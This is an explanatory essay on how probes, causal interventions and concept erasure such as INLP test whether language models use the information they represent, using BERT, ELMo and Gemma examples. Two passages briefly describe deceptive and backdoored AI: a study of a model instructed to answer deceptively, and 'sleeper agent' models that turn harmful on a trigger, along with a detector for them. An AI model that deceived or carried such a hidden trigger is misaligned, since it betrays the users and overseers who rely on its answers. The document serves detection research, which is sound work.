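# Causal interventions on neural networks as evidence that represented content is used

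## Activations, what they carry, and the two questions about use

In a causal intervention on a neural network, a researcher changes part of a trained network's internal state during a run, lets the rest of the computation go on as usual, and records what happens to the output. Researchers use these experiments mainly to test claims about what a network represents, which come up whenever someone explains a network's behaviour by properties of its input. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives a toy case in which the language model BERT labels the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. Testing this suggestion requires knowing what it would mean for some numbers inside BERT to stand for "verb", and how to show that those numbers led to the wrong answer.

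### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network is a long calculation done in a series of layers, each made of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time, over millions or billions of examples, to reduce the network's error on some task. Most language models are trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the ones before it, though BERT is trained to fill in missing words. The dominant design is the transformer, which Millière and Buckner (2026) describe for philosophers in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. A transformer gives every token its own list of numbers and updates the list at each layer, mixing in information from other tokens through a mechanism called attention.

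An activation is the list of numbers that a layer computes for a given input. If the layer has *d* neurons, the activation is a list *h* = (*h*₁, …, *h*_d), which we can picture as a point in *d*-dimensional space. In large language models, *d* is in the thousands.

A direction in this space is a list of numbers *v* = (*v*₁, …, *v*_d) whose squares add up to 1. To find how far an activation lies along it, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results, which gives *v*·*h* = *v*₁*h*₁ + … + *v*_d*h*_d. A single neuron corresponds to a *v* with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. Most directions mix many neurons, which matters when looking for information in a network. Suppose a layer of only two neurons gives (3, −1) and (−1, 3) for two sentences with plural subjects, and (1, −3) and (−3, 1) for two with singular subjects. Each neuron is positive for one plural and one singular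 sentence and negative for the other two, so its sign doesn't help distinguish plural subjects from singular ones. But the two numbers add up to 2 for both plural sentences and to −2 for both singular ones, so the information lies along the diagonal direction *v* = (1/√2, 1/√2).

A subspace consists of a few directions and all their combinations. In ordinary three-dimensional space, for example, a flat plane through the origin is a subspace. Any activation is the sum of a part inside the subspace and a part at right angles to it, so an experimenter can change one part without changing the other. Singular versus plural needs only a line, but a property with many values, such as part of speech, may need a subspace with more dimensions.

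Harding adds one more piece of apparatus, which is to cut the network in two. The upstream part takes an input *s* and produces the activation *h*(*s*); the downstream part takes *h*(*s*) and produces the output:

*S*(*s*) = *S*_Dec(*h*(*s*)), where *h*(*s*) = *S*_Enc(*s*).

The subscripts stand for "encoder" and "decoder". In a transformer, the upstream part would be the layers below the activation and the downstream part the layers above it. The researcher chooses where to divide the network. The division is cleanest when *h*(*s*) covers every token at a layer. If it covers only one token's list, the later layers also receive the other tokens' lists, so information can reach them without passing through *h*(*s*).

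### Vehicle and content

A language model given the words "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", since the subject is "keys". A model that made the verb agree with the nearest noun, "cabinet", would continue with "is". Millière and Buckner describe how psycholinguists test this by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two verbs. Suppose a model passes this test, and its activations at some middle layer lie on one side of a certain direction when the subject is plural and on the other side when it is singular.

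"The representation of number" could refer to two things. One is the activation's position along that direction, which is a fact about values inside the network. Philosophers call this the vehicle. The other is the content, which is what the position stands for, in this case that the subject is plural. The content concerns the sentence and has no location in the network.

People who study networks easily confuse what a model represents (the content) with how it represents it (the vehicle), partly because they use the word "feature" for both. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher who works on biological minds, collects examples from two well-known interpretability papers. In one example, features are parts of the network connected by weights, but a few lines away they are things the network detects in the picture, such as a cat's eyes and whiskers. The essay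 recommends asking about content and vehicle separately, and lists individual units, regions of activation space and directions as possible vehicles.

Harding makes two further points about vehicles that affect how to interpret an experiment. First, a single activation carries no information on its own. The list (3, −1) indicates a plural subject only because the network produces different lists for singular subjects, so the primary carrier of information is the whole pattern of activations across many inputs. Second, one vehicle can carry several contents. Activations that vary with the subject's number may also vary with the sentence's grammatical structure or topic, even when these properties are uncorrelated.

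An experimenter who intervenes in the middle of a run always changes the vehicle, which raises an old worry from the philosophy of mind that content makes no difference to what a computation does. Fodor (1980), in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, argued that if thinking is computation, then mental processes have access only to the formal properties of representations (roughly, their shape or syntax) and never to semantic ones such as truth or reference. His example was a program by Terry Winograd that took requests to stack toy blocks and answered questions about them, though no blocks existed. The programmer had set up the machine's memory as it would have been if there were blocks, so all of the program's "beliefs" were false, and this made no difference to how it ran. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* uses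 a comparison from Fred Dretske: a coin is a quarter because a United States mint made it, but a vending machine responds only to the coin's intrinsic make-up, so a good counterfeit works just as well. A transformer looks like an especially clear case, because its later layers multiply and add numbers by rules that make no reference to subjects or plurals. If the form of a state settles what the network does next, then what the state means seems to make no difference. Philosophers still disagree about this. Rescorla, in *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, rejects the picture of computation as purely formal, while Harbecke and Shagrir (2026), in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, accept that computation is insensitive to content but deny that content is therefore irrelevant.

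### What it takes for a state to cause an output

Saying that a state is "doing work" requires an account of causation, and most of this research relies on interventionism, often without saying so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* starts from the everyday idea that if X causes Y, then changing X in the right way should change Y. In the philosopher James Woodward's version, X causes Y if some suitable intervention on X would change Y.

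The standard illustration is a barometer. Its reading predicts storms very well, because air pressure drives both. But if someone moves the needle by hand, the weather stays as it was. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to a value from outside, as opposed to finding it there, and with this notation the difference takes two lines:

P(storm | reading = low) ≠ P(storm)

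P(storm | do(reading = low)) = P(storm)

A network's internal state can correlate with its output without causing it, just as a barometer reading correlates with a storm. A plural subject such as "keys" affects both the middle layers and the final choice between "are" and "is". A middle-layer state that seems to represent a plural subject would therefore occur with plural verbs across thousands of sentences, even if no later layer used that state.

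Most of the difficulty lies in defining a "suitable" intervention, for which the encyclopedia's entry gives Woodward's four conditions. The intervention must fix the value of X by itself, cutting X off from its usual causes. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Nothing that causes the intervention may affect Y by such a route either. And the intervention must leave Y's other causes unchanged. A drug trial without a placebo group can break the second condition, since being given any pill may help patients recover. The conditions use causal terms, so they do not explain causation in terms of something simpler. But they do not require experimenters to know already whether X causes Y, so experimenters can still learn something from the result.

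Networks are unusually good subjects in some of these respects. A researcher can overwrite any value in any layer and run the same sentence again with everything else identical, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. The second and fourth conditions are harder to meet, because one vehicle can carry several contents. In an example Harding imagines, BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children [MASK] at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". An experimenter removes the information about grammatical number from the activation and predicts that the two verbs will become about equally likely, and they do. But, as with the pill, the intervention has a second effect. It also scrambles the information about which words depend on which, and that may be why BERT no longer prefers the correct verb.

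Interventionism also makes causal claims relative to a comparison and a background. For one sentence *s* and one direction *v*, the effect of the state on the verb is a difference:

P("are" | do(*v*·*h* = *a*), *s*) − P("are" | do(*v*·*h* = *b*), *s*),

where *a* is a value typical of plural subjects and *b* one typical of singular subjects. With other values, or another sentence, the difference may be larger, or zero. So a result for "The keys to the cabinet" does not automatically carry over to longer sentences, or to values of *a* far outside the range that the network normally produces.

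### Harding's three criteria

Machine-learning researchers often call any intermediate activation a "representation". At the other extreme, as Millière and Buckner note, some writers keep the word for states that a creature can use offline, in conscious planning or imagination, and on that standard a language model has none. Harding wants a notion between the two, strong enough to explain why a system succeeds or fails at a task and definite enough to test. It has three criteria. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if:

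1. the pattern bears information about the property (information);
2. the system uses that information to perform its task (use);
3. an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input (misrepresentation).

In the example of the keys and the cabinet, the first criterion is met if one can tell from the activations whether the subject is plural. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations. According to Harding, the second criterion is met if the output would get worse after an intervention that reduced the information about number that the downstream part decodes from the activation, and left the activation otherwise unchanged. Such an intervention is difficult because nobody knows in advance how the downstream part decodes the activation, and because the intervention can also change other information, as in the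 example of the waving man.

Without the third criterion, that a state can be in error, the other two let in too much. Millière and Buckner explain why with a standard example about frogs. Flies set off a certain state in the frog's brain, and occasionally a bee does too. If the state represents whatever sets it off, it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. A state that cannot be wrong is hard to distinguish from a mere link in a causal chain. For the language model, then, it must be possible for the activation to lie on the plural side while the subject is singular, and for this to count as an error in the state. Researchers can look for such cases experimentally, but the standard for what counts as an error has to come from something other than the experiments.

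Theories differ over what gives a state its content, and Harding deliberately does not choose among them. In Nicholas Shea's varitel semantics, a component represents a property when it carries correlational information about that property that helps explain how the system performs a "task function", a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. The criteria of information and use fit this account directly. For an artificial network, the task on which researchers assess it can stand in for the task function, although a modern language model goes through several kinds of training and people then use it for tasks that none of them targeted. Other theories tie content to biological or learned function, and stress either the mechanism that produces the state (Karen Neander) or the one that consumes it (Ruth Millikan). Still others tie content to the role a state plays among other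 states. Harding hopes that defenders of each theory can take the criteria and add what their own theory requires.

For that reason Harding calls the criteria building blocks of a theory of representation rather than necessary and sufficient conditions. Later writers have sometimes gone further. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner present all three as requirements of mainstream theories. In their 2026 survey they are more cautious about the third, the possibility of error. Following David Chalmers, they treat it more as a test that a theory of content has to pass than as something that determines what a given state means. The more cautious view seems right, because even if a researcher showed that number information is present and used, a philosopher could still reasonably ask what makes it information *about the subject*.

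### From decodable to used, and from used to content

Getting from "one can read the subject's number off the activations" to "the model writes 'are' because it represents the subject as plural" requires two separate inferences, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for the other.

A network may not use the information that can be decoded from its activations. Millière and Buckner compare a network to a pond into which someone has thrown block letters that spell a word. An observer with good enough instruments might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond does nothing with it. Similarly, a middle layer could encode whether the subject is singular or plural in a form that a probe easily detects, while the later layers use some other state to get the verb right. To test directly whether the network relies on a state, researchers have to change that state and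 observe the effect downstream.

The other inference goes from the claim that a vehicle is used to the claim that its content has a causal role. Suppose someone moves the activation along the direction from the plural to the singular side, leaving the other information intact, and the model now writes "The keys to the cabinet is". By the interventionist standard, the position along that direction is a cause of the verb. This result is more informative than a drop in performance. Millière and Buckner ask that altering a representation should change behaviour in an intelligible way that fits its supposed content, and a switch from "are" to "is" fits "the subject is plural". It fits "the next verb is plural" equally well, and perhaps "the first noun ends in *s*", since these often occur together in ordinary English sentences. Even if further experiments excluded these rivals, someone who shares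 Fodor's picture could accept every measurement and still hold that the numbers would have had the same effect on the verb if they had meant something else, or nothing.

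## What a successful probe shows and does not show

To test with a probe whether a middle layer of a language model carries the number of the subject, a researcher goes through four steps:

1. Run several thousand sentences through the model and save the activation *h* that the layer computes for each.
2. Label each sentence "singular" or "plural", by hand or with a parser.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the label from *h*, leaving the model's own weights as they are.
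4. Test the classifier on sentences that played no part in its training.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write a linear probe as *ŷ* = *g*(*Wh* + *b*), where training sets the numbers in *W* and *b*, and *g* turns *Wh* + *b* into a prediction. For a property with two values, *W* can be a single list of weights *w*, and the probe predicts "plural" whenever *w*·*h* + *b* is positive. A researcher who suspects a more complicated encoding can instead use a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with hidden layers. If guessing would get 50% of the new sentences right and the probe gets 95%, the subject's number is decodable from that layer.

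### Two networks with the same state

None of the four steps involves the layers above *h*, where any use of the information would have to occur. Suppose two networks both compute the state *h* = (*n*, *m*) for every sentence, where *n* is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and *m* is 1 for a question and −1 for a statement. Network A outputs *n*, and Network B outputs *m*.

A probe for number with weights *w* = (1, 0) scores 100% on both networks. Because the activations and labels are the same in both cases, no analysis of *h* alone could distinguish A from B. An experimenter can distinguish them by flipping the sign of *n* and leaving *m* alone, which changes A's output for every sentence but never changes B's.

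As with the barometer, correlation with the output is a poor substitute for this experiment. If *n* and *m* happen to agree in 90% of the test sentences, the number probe will match B's output in 90% of them.

The weights of a perfect probe can also mislead. With *w* = (1, 0.9), the probe's score is *n* + 0.9*m*, which is 1.9 or 0.1 for plural subjects and −0.1 or −1.9 for singular ones. This probe is also right every time, but nearly half of its weight is on *m*, which has nothing to do with the subject.

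### Why information is cheap

Networks A and B carry *n* because the example says so. Real networks carry almost everything about their input, for a reason that Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, set out with a short proof. They measure how much a representation *R* tells us about a property *T* by the mutual information

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*),

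where *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, in bits, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty left once we know *R*. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, says that no calculation on some data can add information about *T* that the data lacked.

Now assume that BERT never gives two different sentences the same activations. Then there is a function BERT⁻¹ that takes the activations back to the sentence *S*, and the inequality applies in both directions:

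*I*(*T*; *S*) ≥ *I*(*T*; BERT(*S*)) ≥ *I*(*T*; BERT⁻¹(BERT(*S*))) = *I*(*T*; *S*).

The sentence can be reconstructed from BERT's activations, so the activations hold exactly as much information about parts of speech, or anything else, as the sentence does. A strong enough probe with enough training data could therefore recover any property that the sentence determines.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed, without proving it, that different sentences produce different activations. The assumption was reasonable because there are countably many sentences and uncountably many possible activations, which makes an exact match very unlikely. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved it for transformer language models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They also found no collisions in billions of tests on six models, and they built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact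 input text from the activations. Their proof shows that the property holds when the weights are random and that training preserves it, so even an untrained transformer, which cannot do anything useful, loses no information about its input.

This doesn't make every probing result trivial, because the theorem concerns full activations, and a single direction or small subspace can lose information. The theorem also doesn't address how hard the information is to extract. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies the same inverse problem, in which only one input fits a given set of activations but finding that input efficiently is hard. A probe therefore mostly shows how easy a property is to extract from a network.

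### How much the probe itself contributes

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) was an early attempt to separate the activations' contribution to a probe's accuracy from the probe's own. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers, for part of speech, using 45 tags. For comparison, they made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on part of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

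| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes predict parts of speech with practically the same accuracy. But the large MLP learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence that ELMo had organised words that way.

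Accuracy and selectivity also favored different layers of ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), which would suggest that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But their selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe was using this as a shortcut.

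Pimentel and colleagues objected that memorising words is a large part of knowing a language, so a good probe shouldn't be penalised for it. The ideal solver of a control task is a lookup table. They recommended using the most accurate probe available, since a probe's mistakes can only make the estimate of mutual information too low. That is correct if the aim is to measure information, but by their own theorem we would learn about the language from a perfect probe and nothing about the network.

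Pimentel and colleagues ran into the same problem in their experiments. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers whatever its context. For grammatical relations between words, the estimate for BERT was higher in all eleven languages, but by 12% at most. For parts of speech, it was higher in only five languages and lower in the other six. The lower estimates can't be true of the real quantities if BERT's activations determine the word. The probes had failed to extract everything from a limited amount of training data. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should try to define ease of extraction properly.

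Voita and Titov (2020) offered one such definition in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Roughly, they count the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A property that only a complicated probe can extract gets a long description, even if the probe is highly accurate.

Another weakness of random labels as a control is that activations may encode them, since each label depends only on the word, and the activations carry the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this possibility. It reports a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. A related worry applies to causal abstraction, where a powerful enough alignment map can match a network to almost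 any simple model.

Researchers still use control tasks, now often with a control for whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on states from a model's written reasoning to predict whether patching in a given state will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. To control for this, one set of control probes was trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC (the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. The probes had therefore picked up more than position, though this result still concerns only what can be decoded from the states.

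### Properties that the task does not need

A selective probe could still find something that the network never uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network tell the three answers apart. They trained other networks on a sample of the same size in which tense varied, then probed both kinds of network for tense. They made similar sets with only singular subjects and with only singular objects.

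Probes scored almost the same whether or not the property varied in the network's training data. For one recurrent network, the tense probe scored 82.8% after training on only past-tense sentences and 82.9% after ordinary training, while guessing would score 50%. The corresponding scores were 78.8% and 79.5% for subject number, and 75.5% and 76.1% for object number. The probes could not have reached these scores by memorising vocabulary, because the words that revealed the property were different in their training and test sentences.

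The networks started from word embeddings, lists of numbers representing individual words, that had been trained earlier on other text. Much of the information came from these embeddings. When the networks started from random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. A probe on a network trained for one task may therefore detect information learned in training for another. Even with random embeddings, though, the accuracies stayed above 50% and were again about equal whether or not tense had varied in training.

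Ravichander and colleagues showed that a probe can detect information that is irrelevant to a network's task. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted a *c*, which had no bearing on the answer, into a randomly chosen half of the strings. A probe could still detect the *c* with accuracy far above chance. The probe did worse on networks with fewer hidden units, which suggests that spare capacity lets irrelevant information survive.

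The study used small recurrent networks, and its probes for tense and number were MLPs with 200 hidden units, so someone who trusts only linear probes could discount some of the results. But it shows that a probe can decode a property with high accuracy even when that property is useless for the task, as one would expect if networks keep nearly all the information in their inputs.

### From a probe's weights to the features a network uses

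Neither of these studies changed a network's state while it ran. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did so in *Decodability is Not Causality*, with a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. They instructed the model to answer deceptively and gave it factual statements, to which it responded "True" or "False". At layer 20, the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

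To see what the probe was picking up, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large fixed stock:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each direction *d*ᵢ is called a feature, and *f*ᵢ is how active it is for the current input. This autoencoder had 16,384 features, most of them inactive for any given input. The formula also implies that the probe's score, *w*·*h*, is approximately the sum of the terms *f*ᵢ(*w*·*d*ᵢ), one for each feature.

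Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways. The first ranking used the size of *w*·*d*ᵢ, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. The second used gradients, which estimate how much a tiny change in the feature would shift the model's output toward "True" or "False". Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings, and the overall rank correlation was 0.10.

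They then removed features by subtracting *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ from the activation and letting the run continue. Removing 16 features from near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the removals had not simply broken it. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's own score more, by 24% compared with 5% for the shared features.

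A further comparison, averaged over five repetitions, shows where the probe's weights went wrong:

| What the experimenters removed | Answers that flipped (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1 |
| 16 features chosen by alignment with the probe and activity | 17.6 |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1 |
| 16 features highest by gradient | 5.4 |
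| 16 random features | 0.8 |

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The probe's direction as a whole affected the answers, so the model was using at least some of what the probe decoded. But choosing features by the probe's weights alone failed to identify the ones responsible, which is the same problem as with the (1, 0.9) probe, in thousands of dimensions. A feature can align closely with the probe but rarely be active. Choosing features by both alignment and activity recovered nearly the whole effect.

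The difference between shared and probe-only features shrank when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The figures were then 12.2% for shared features, 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random features. The study covers only one model, one layer and one task. Removing the shared features also did not make the model honest. In a run on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 answers that flipped went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

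### Decoding the brain, and the case for linear probes

Neuroscientists dispute a similar inference. They train classifiers on brain scans to tell which stimulus a person is looking at, and often conclude that the scanned brain region represents whatever the classifier can distinguish. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false.

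Some of the evidence comes from brain regions whose function other methods had already established. The visual area V5/MT+ specialises in motion, and most of its cells respond to a particular direction of movement. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, fewer than half of the cells are sensitive to motion. Yet one study decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. The likely cause is a bias in how V1 responds to different directions, which scans can detect and V5/MT+ lacks. Failure to decode is equally unreliable as evidence. In parts of the monkey brain where single cells clearly distinguish individual faces, a classifier using scans could not.

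Ritchie and colleagues also give the best argument for the other side. The retina already contains all the information that the visual system can act on, so the visual system's task must be to put that information into a usable form. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and a single neuron can do roughly the same. If a linear classifier can decode a property, a neuron further along could read it off in one step. On this view, linear decodability tests whether information is in a usable form, so it is no objection that information is easy to find.

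The argument is stronger for artificial networks than for brains. A brain scan measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue that each contain many cells, and no neuron receives those measurements as input. A linear probe reads the same activations that the network passes to its later layers, and it computes a weighted sum of them, as an artificial neuron does. If the probe succeeds, some setting of the later weights would let the network use the property easily.

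The actual weights may not do so. Ritchie and colleagues reply that even linear classifiers are "informationally greedy": they use any combination of inputs that separates the classes, whether or not the brain uses the same one. The reply also applies to artificial networks. Network B's state holds *n* as a number by itself, the most convenient form possible for the next layer, but the output does not depend on it. A successful linear probe therefore supports the claim that a property is *available*, but does not show that the network uses it.

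Decoding can also lead researchers to mistake one code for another. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which a decoder recovered the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features. A systematic rule connecting the two notations was enough for the decoding to succeed.

Ritchie and colleagues propose strengthening the inference for brains by using a psychological model to connect the decoded patterns to behaviour. In two studies of how people sort objects into categories, for example, people responded faster when their brain activity lay further from the classifier's boundary, as a standard theory of decisions predicts. This makes it more plausible that the brain uses information in the form the classifier decodes, though the evidence is still correlational.

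For some purposes, such as detecting misbehaviour, it doesn't matter whether the network uses what a probe finds. Barez and colleagues give the example of "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger in the prompt makes them behave harmfully. In 2024, researchers built a detector from the difference between a model's activations when it answered "yes" and "no" to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The detector identified triggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, although the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. To explain *why* a model misbehaves, however, Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and testing these by intervention. Amnesic probing, for instance, erases the decoded property and measures how the model's behaviour changes.

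## Erasing a property and measuring what the network loses

Concept erasure means changing a network's activations so that a probe can no longer decode a chosen property from them. It uses probes, which on their own only observe the network, to decide what to change. If BERT relies on parts of speech to predict words, its predictions should get worse once that information is removed. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) built a test on this reasoning.

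### Iterative nullspace projection

To do the erasing, they used an algorithm called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project every activation onto the directions that the probe ignores (its nullspace).
3. Train a new probe on what remains and repeat, until the new probe scores within one percentage point of always guessing the commonest label.
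4. Feed the erased activations to the rest of the network and compare its output with the original.

For a property with two values, the probe has a single direction *w*, which we can scale to length 1. Step 2 then replaces *h* with

*h̃* = *h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*.

In Network A from the previous section, the state is (*n*, *m*) and the output is *n*. If a probe has *w* = (1, 0), erasing that direction turns the state (1, 1) into (0, 1), and A's output is then the same for plural and singular subjects. Erasing a property from a real network usually takes many rounds, because other directions also predict it. A probe for twelve parts of speech has a direction for each, so every round removes up to twelve directions.

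Deleting hundreds of directions from an activation could harm the network no matter what information those directions carry. Elazar and colleagues therefore also delete the same number of random directions. If deleting random directions does as much harm as erasing the property, the experiment gives no evidence that the network used the property.

Erasing a property can also remove information correlated with it, as a word's position is with its grammatical role. Their second control addresses this by attaching the correct label, as 32 extra numbers, to each erased activation and retraining the later layers. If performance recovers, the missing label is enough to explain the damage. This control is weaker than the first because retraining changes the network under study. Adding the labels to intact activations and retraining also raised accuracy by three to four points, so the retrained layers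 had learned new uses for the labels.

### What BERT lost

The main experiment erased six properties from BERT's last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Without any erasure, BERT was right 94% of the time, because the word it was predicting was included in its input. The figures below are percentages except the number of directions.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal | After restoring the label |
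|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named-entity type | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Erasing the twelve coarse parts of speech gave the clearest result. It lowered performance by 32 points, while removing as many random directions lowered it by fewer than five. A probe detected the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for guessing, but erasing that property did not lower performance.

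Results for the dependency label, which gives a word's grammatical relation to another word, show why the random control is needed. To erase the label, INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 7.1%. Removing that many dimensions at random cut accuracy to 12.3%. Restoring the label brought accuracy back to only 73.8%, so the erasure had also destroyed other information. Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency information matters for predicting words, but this experiment is poor evidence for that.

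Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between the accuracy of a probe and the importance of the property (p = 0.87). Six cases are too few to rule out anything but a very strong correlation, and INLP removed more directions for some properties than for others. The result for phrase boundaries is more convincing, because a probe detected them accurately but erasing them did not hurt the network's performance.

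In a second version of the experiment, a mask hid the word, and BERT had to infer it from the context. Erasing the coarse part of speech then lowered accuracy by 74 points on conjunctions and 66 on determiners such as "the", but only 9 on nouns. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" in one sentence and "a" with "final" in another. Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after it. These are the errors we would expect if BERT no longer had information about which kind of word belonged in the sentence. General damage would not obviously produce this pattern, and random removal did not reduce accuracy on determiners.

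### Finding a use that does not exist

Network B outputs only *m*, which tells questions from statements, and never uses *n*, the number of the subject. Suppose that the researcher's sentences happen to include only plural questions and singular statements. The two numbers then always agree, and a probe for number may well learn *w* = (1, 1)/√2. Projecting out this direction gives

(1, 1) − √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 0),

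and (−1, −1) also becomes (0, 0). B can now only guess whether the sentence is a question. An amnesic probing experiment would report that B uses the number of the subject.

Neither control detects the mistake. If we take B's answer from the sign of its second number, the answer is right 75% of the time on average after removing a random direction, but only 50% of the time after the erasure. B therefore seems to depend specifically on grammatical number. Restoring the label also fully restores B's accuracy, because the subject's grammatical number indicates whether each of these sentences is a question, and a retrained output layer can learn to rely on it.

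No probe can separate two properties that always occur together in the data. But Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can rely on other features even when the property's own features are enough for a perfect probe. Common ways of training a linear classifier favour a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, so the classifier will give some weight to other features if they help increase that distance.

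Suppose the first number varies in strength, so that the plural sentences give (0.2, 1) and (1, −1), and the singular ones give (−0.2, −1) and (−1, 1). A probe that uses only the first number is always right, but its nearest examples are 0.2 from the boundary. A probe with weights proportional to (1, 0.5) is also always right, and its nearest examples are 0.45 away. Training would therefore favor the tilted probe. Projecting out its direction, (1, 0.5), changes the second number from *m* to 0.8*m* − 0.4*n*, where *n* is the first number. B uses the second number, so the erasure makes B depend on *n*, which it did not do before.

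Kumar and colleagues tested this on "clean" classifiers, which they kept from using the property by training each one only on examples with a single value of it. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the property to erase was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". INLP should have left this classifier unharmed. Instead, it eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation between negation and contradiction that they tried, except zero. On two tasks with tweets, where the properties were the author's gender and race, the clean classifiers ended below 60% accuracy.

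Stopping the erasure earlier did not solve the problem. In an artificial task, a classifier had to detect number words, and the property to erase was sentence length. When the two were 80% correlated, by the time the classifier's accuracy began to fall, changing the length shifted its predicted probability by about 25%, more than before the erasure. Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing will falsely indicate that models use such properties. A drop in accuracy after INLP is therefore not enough to establish that a model uses the erased property, although their results do not show that the findings about BERT are wrong.

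### Missing a use that does exist

INLP removes only what a linear probe can find. Suppose a layer outputs (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for plural subjects and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for singular ones. The average output is (0, 0) in both cases, so the best-fitting linear probe gives both values zero weight. But a later layer could still tell plural from singular by multiplying the two values. If the network also had a linear copy of this information, INLP would delete that copy, but the network might keep using the nonlinear one.

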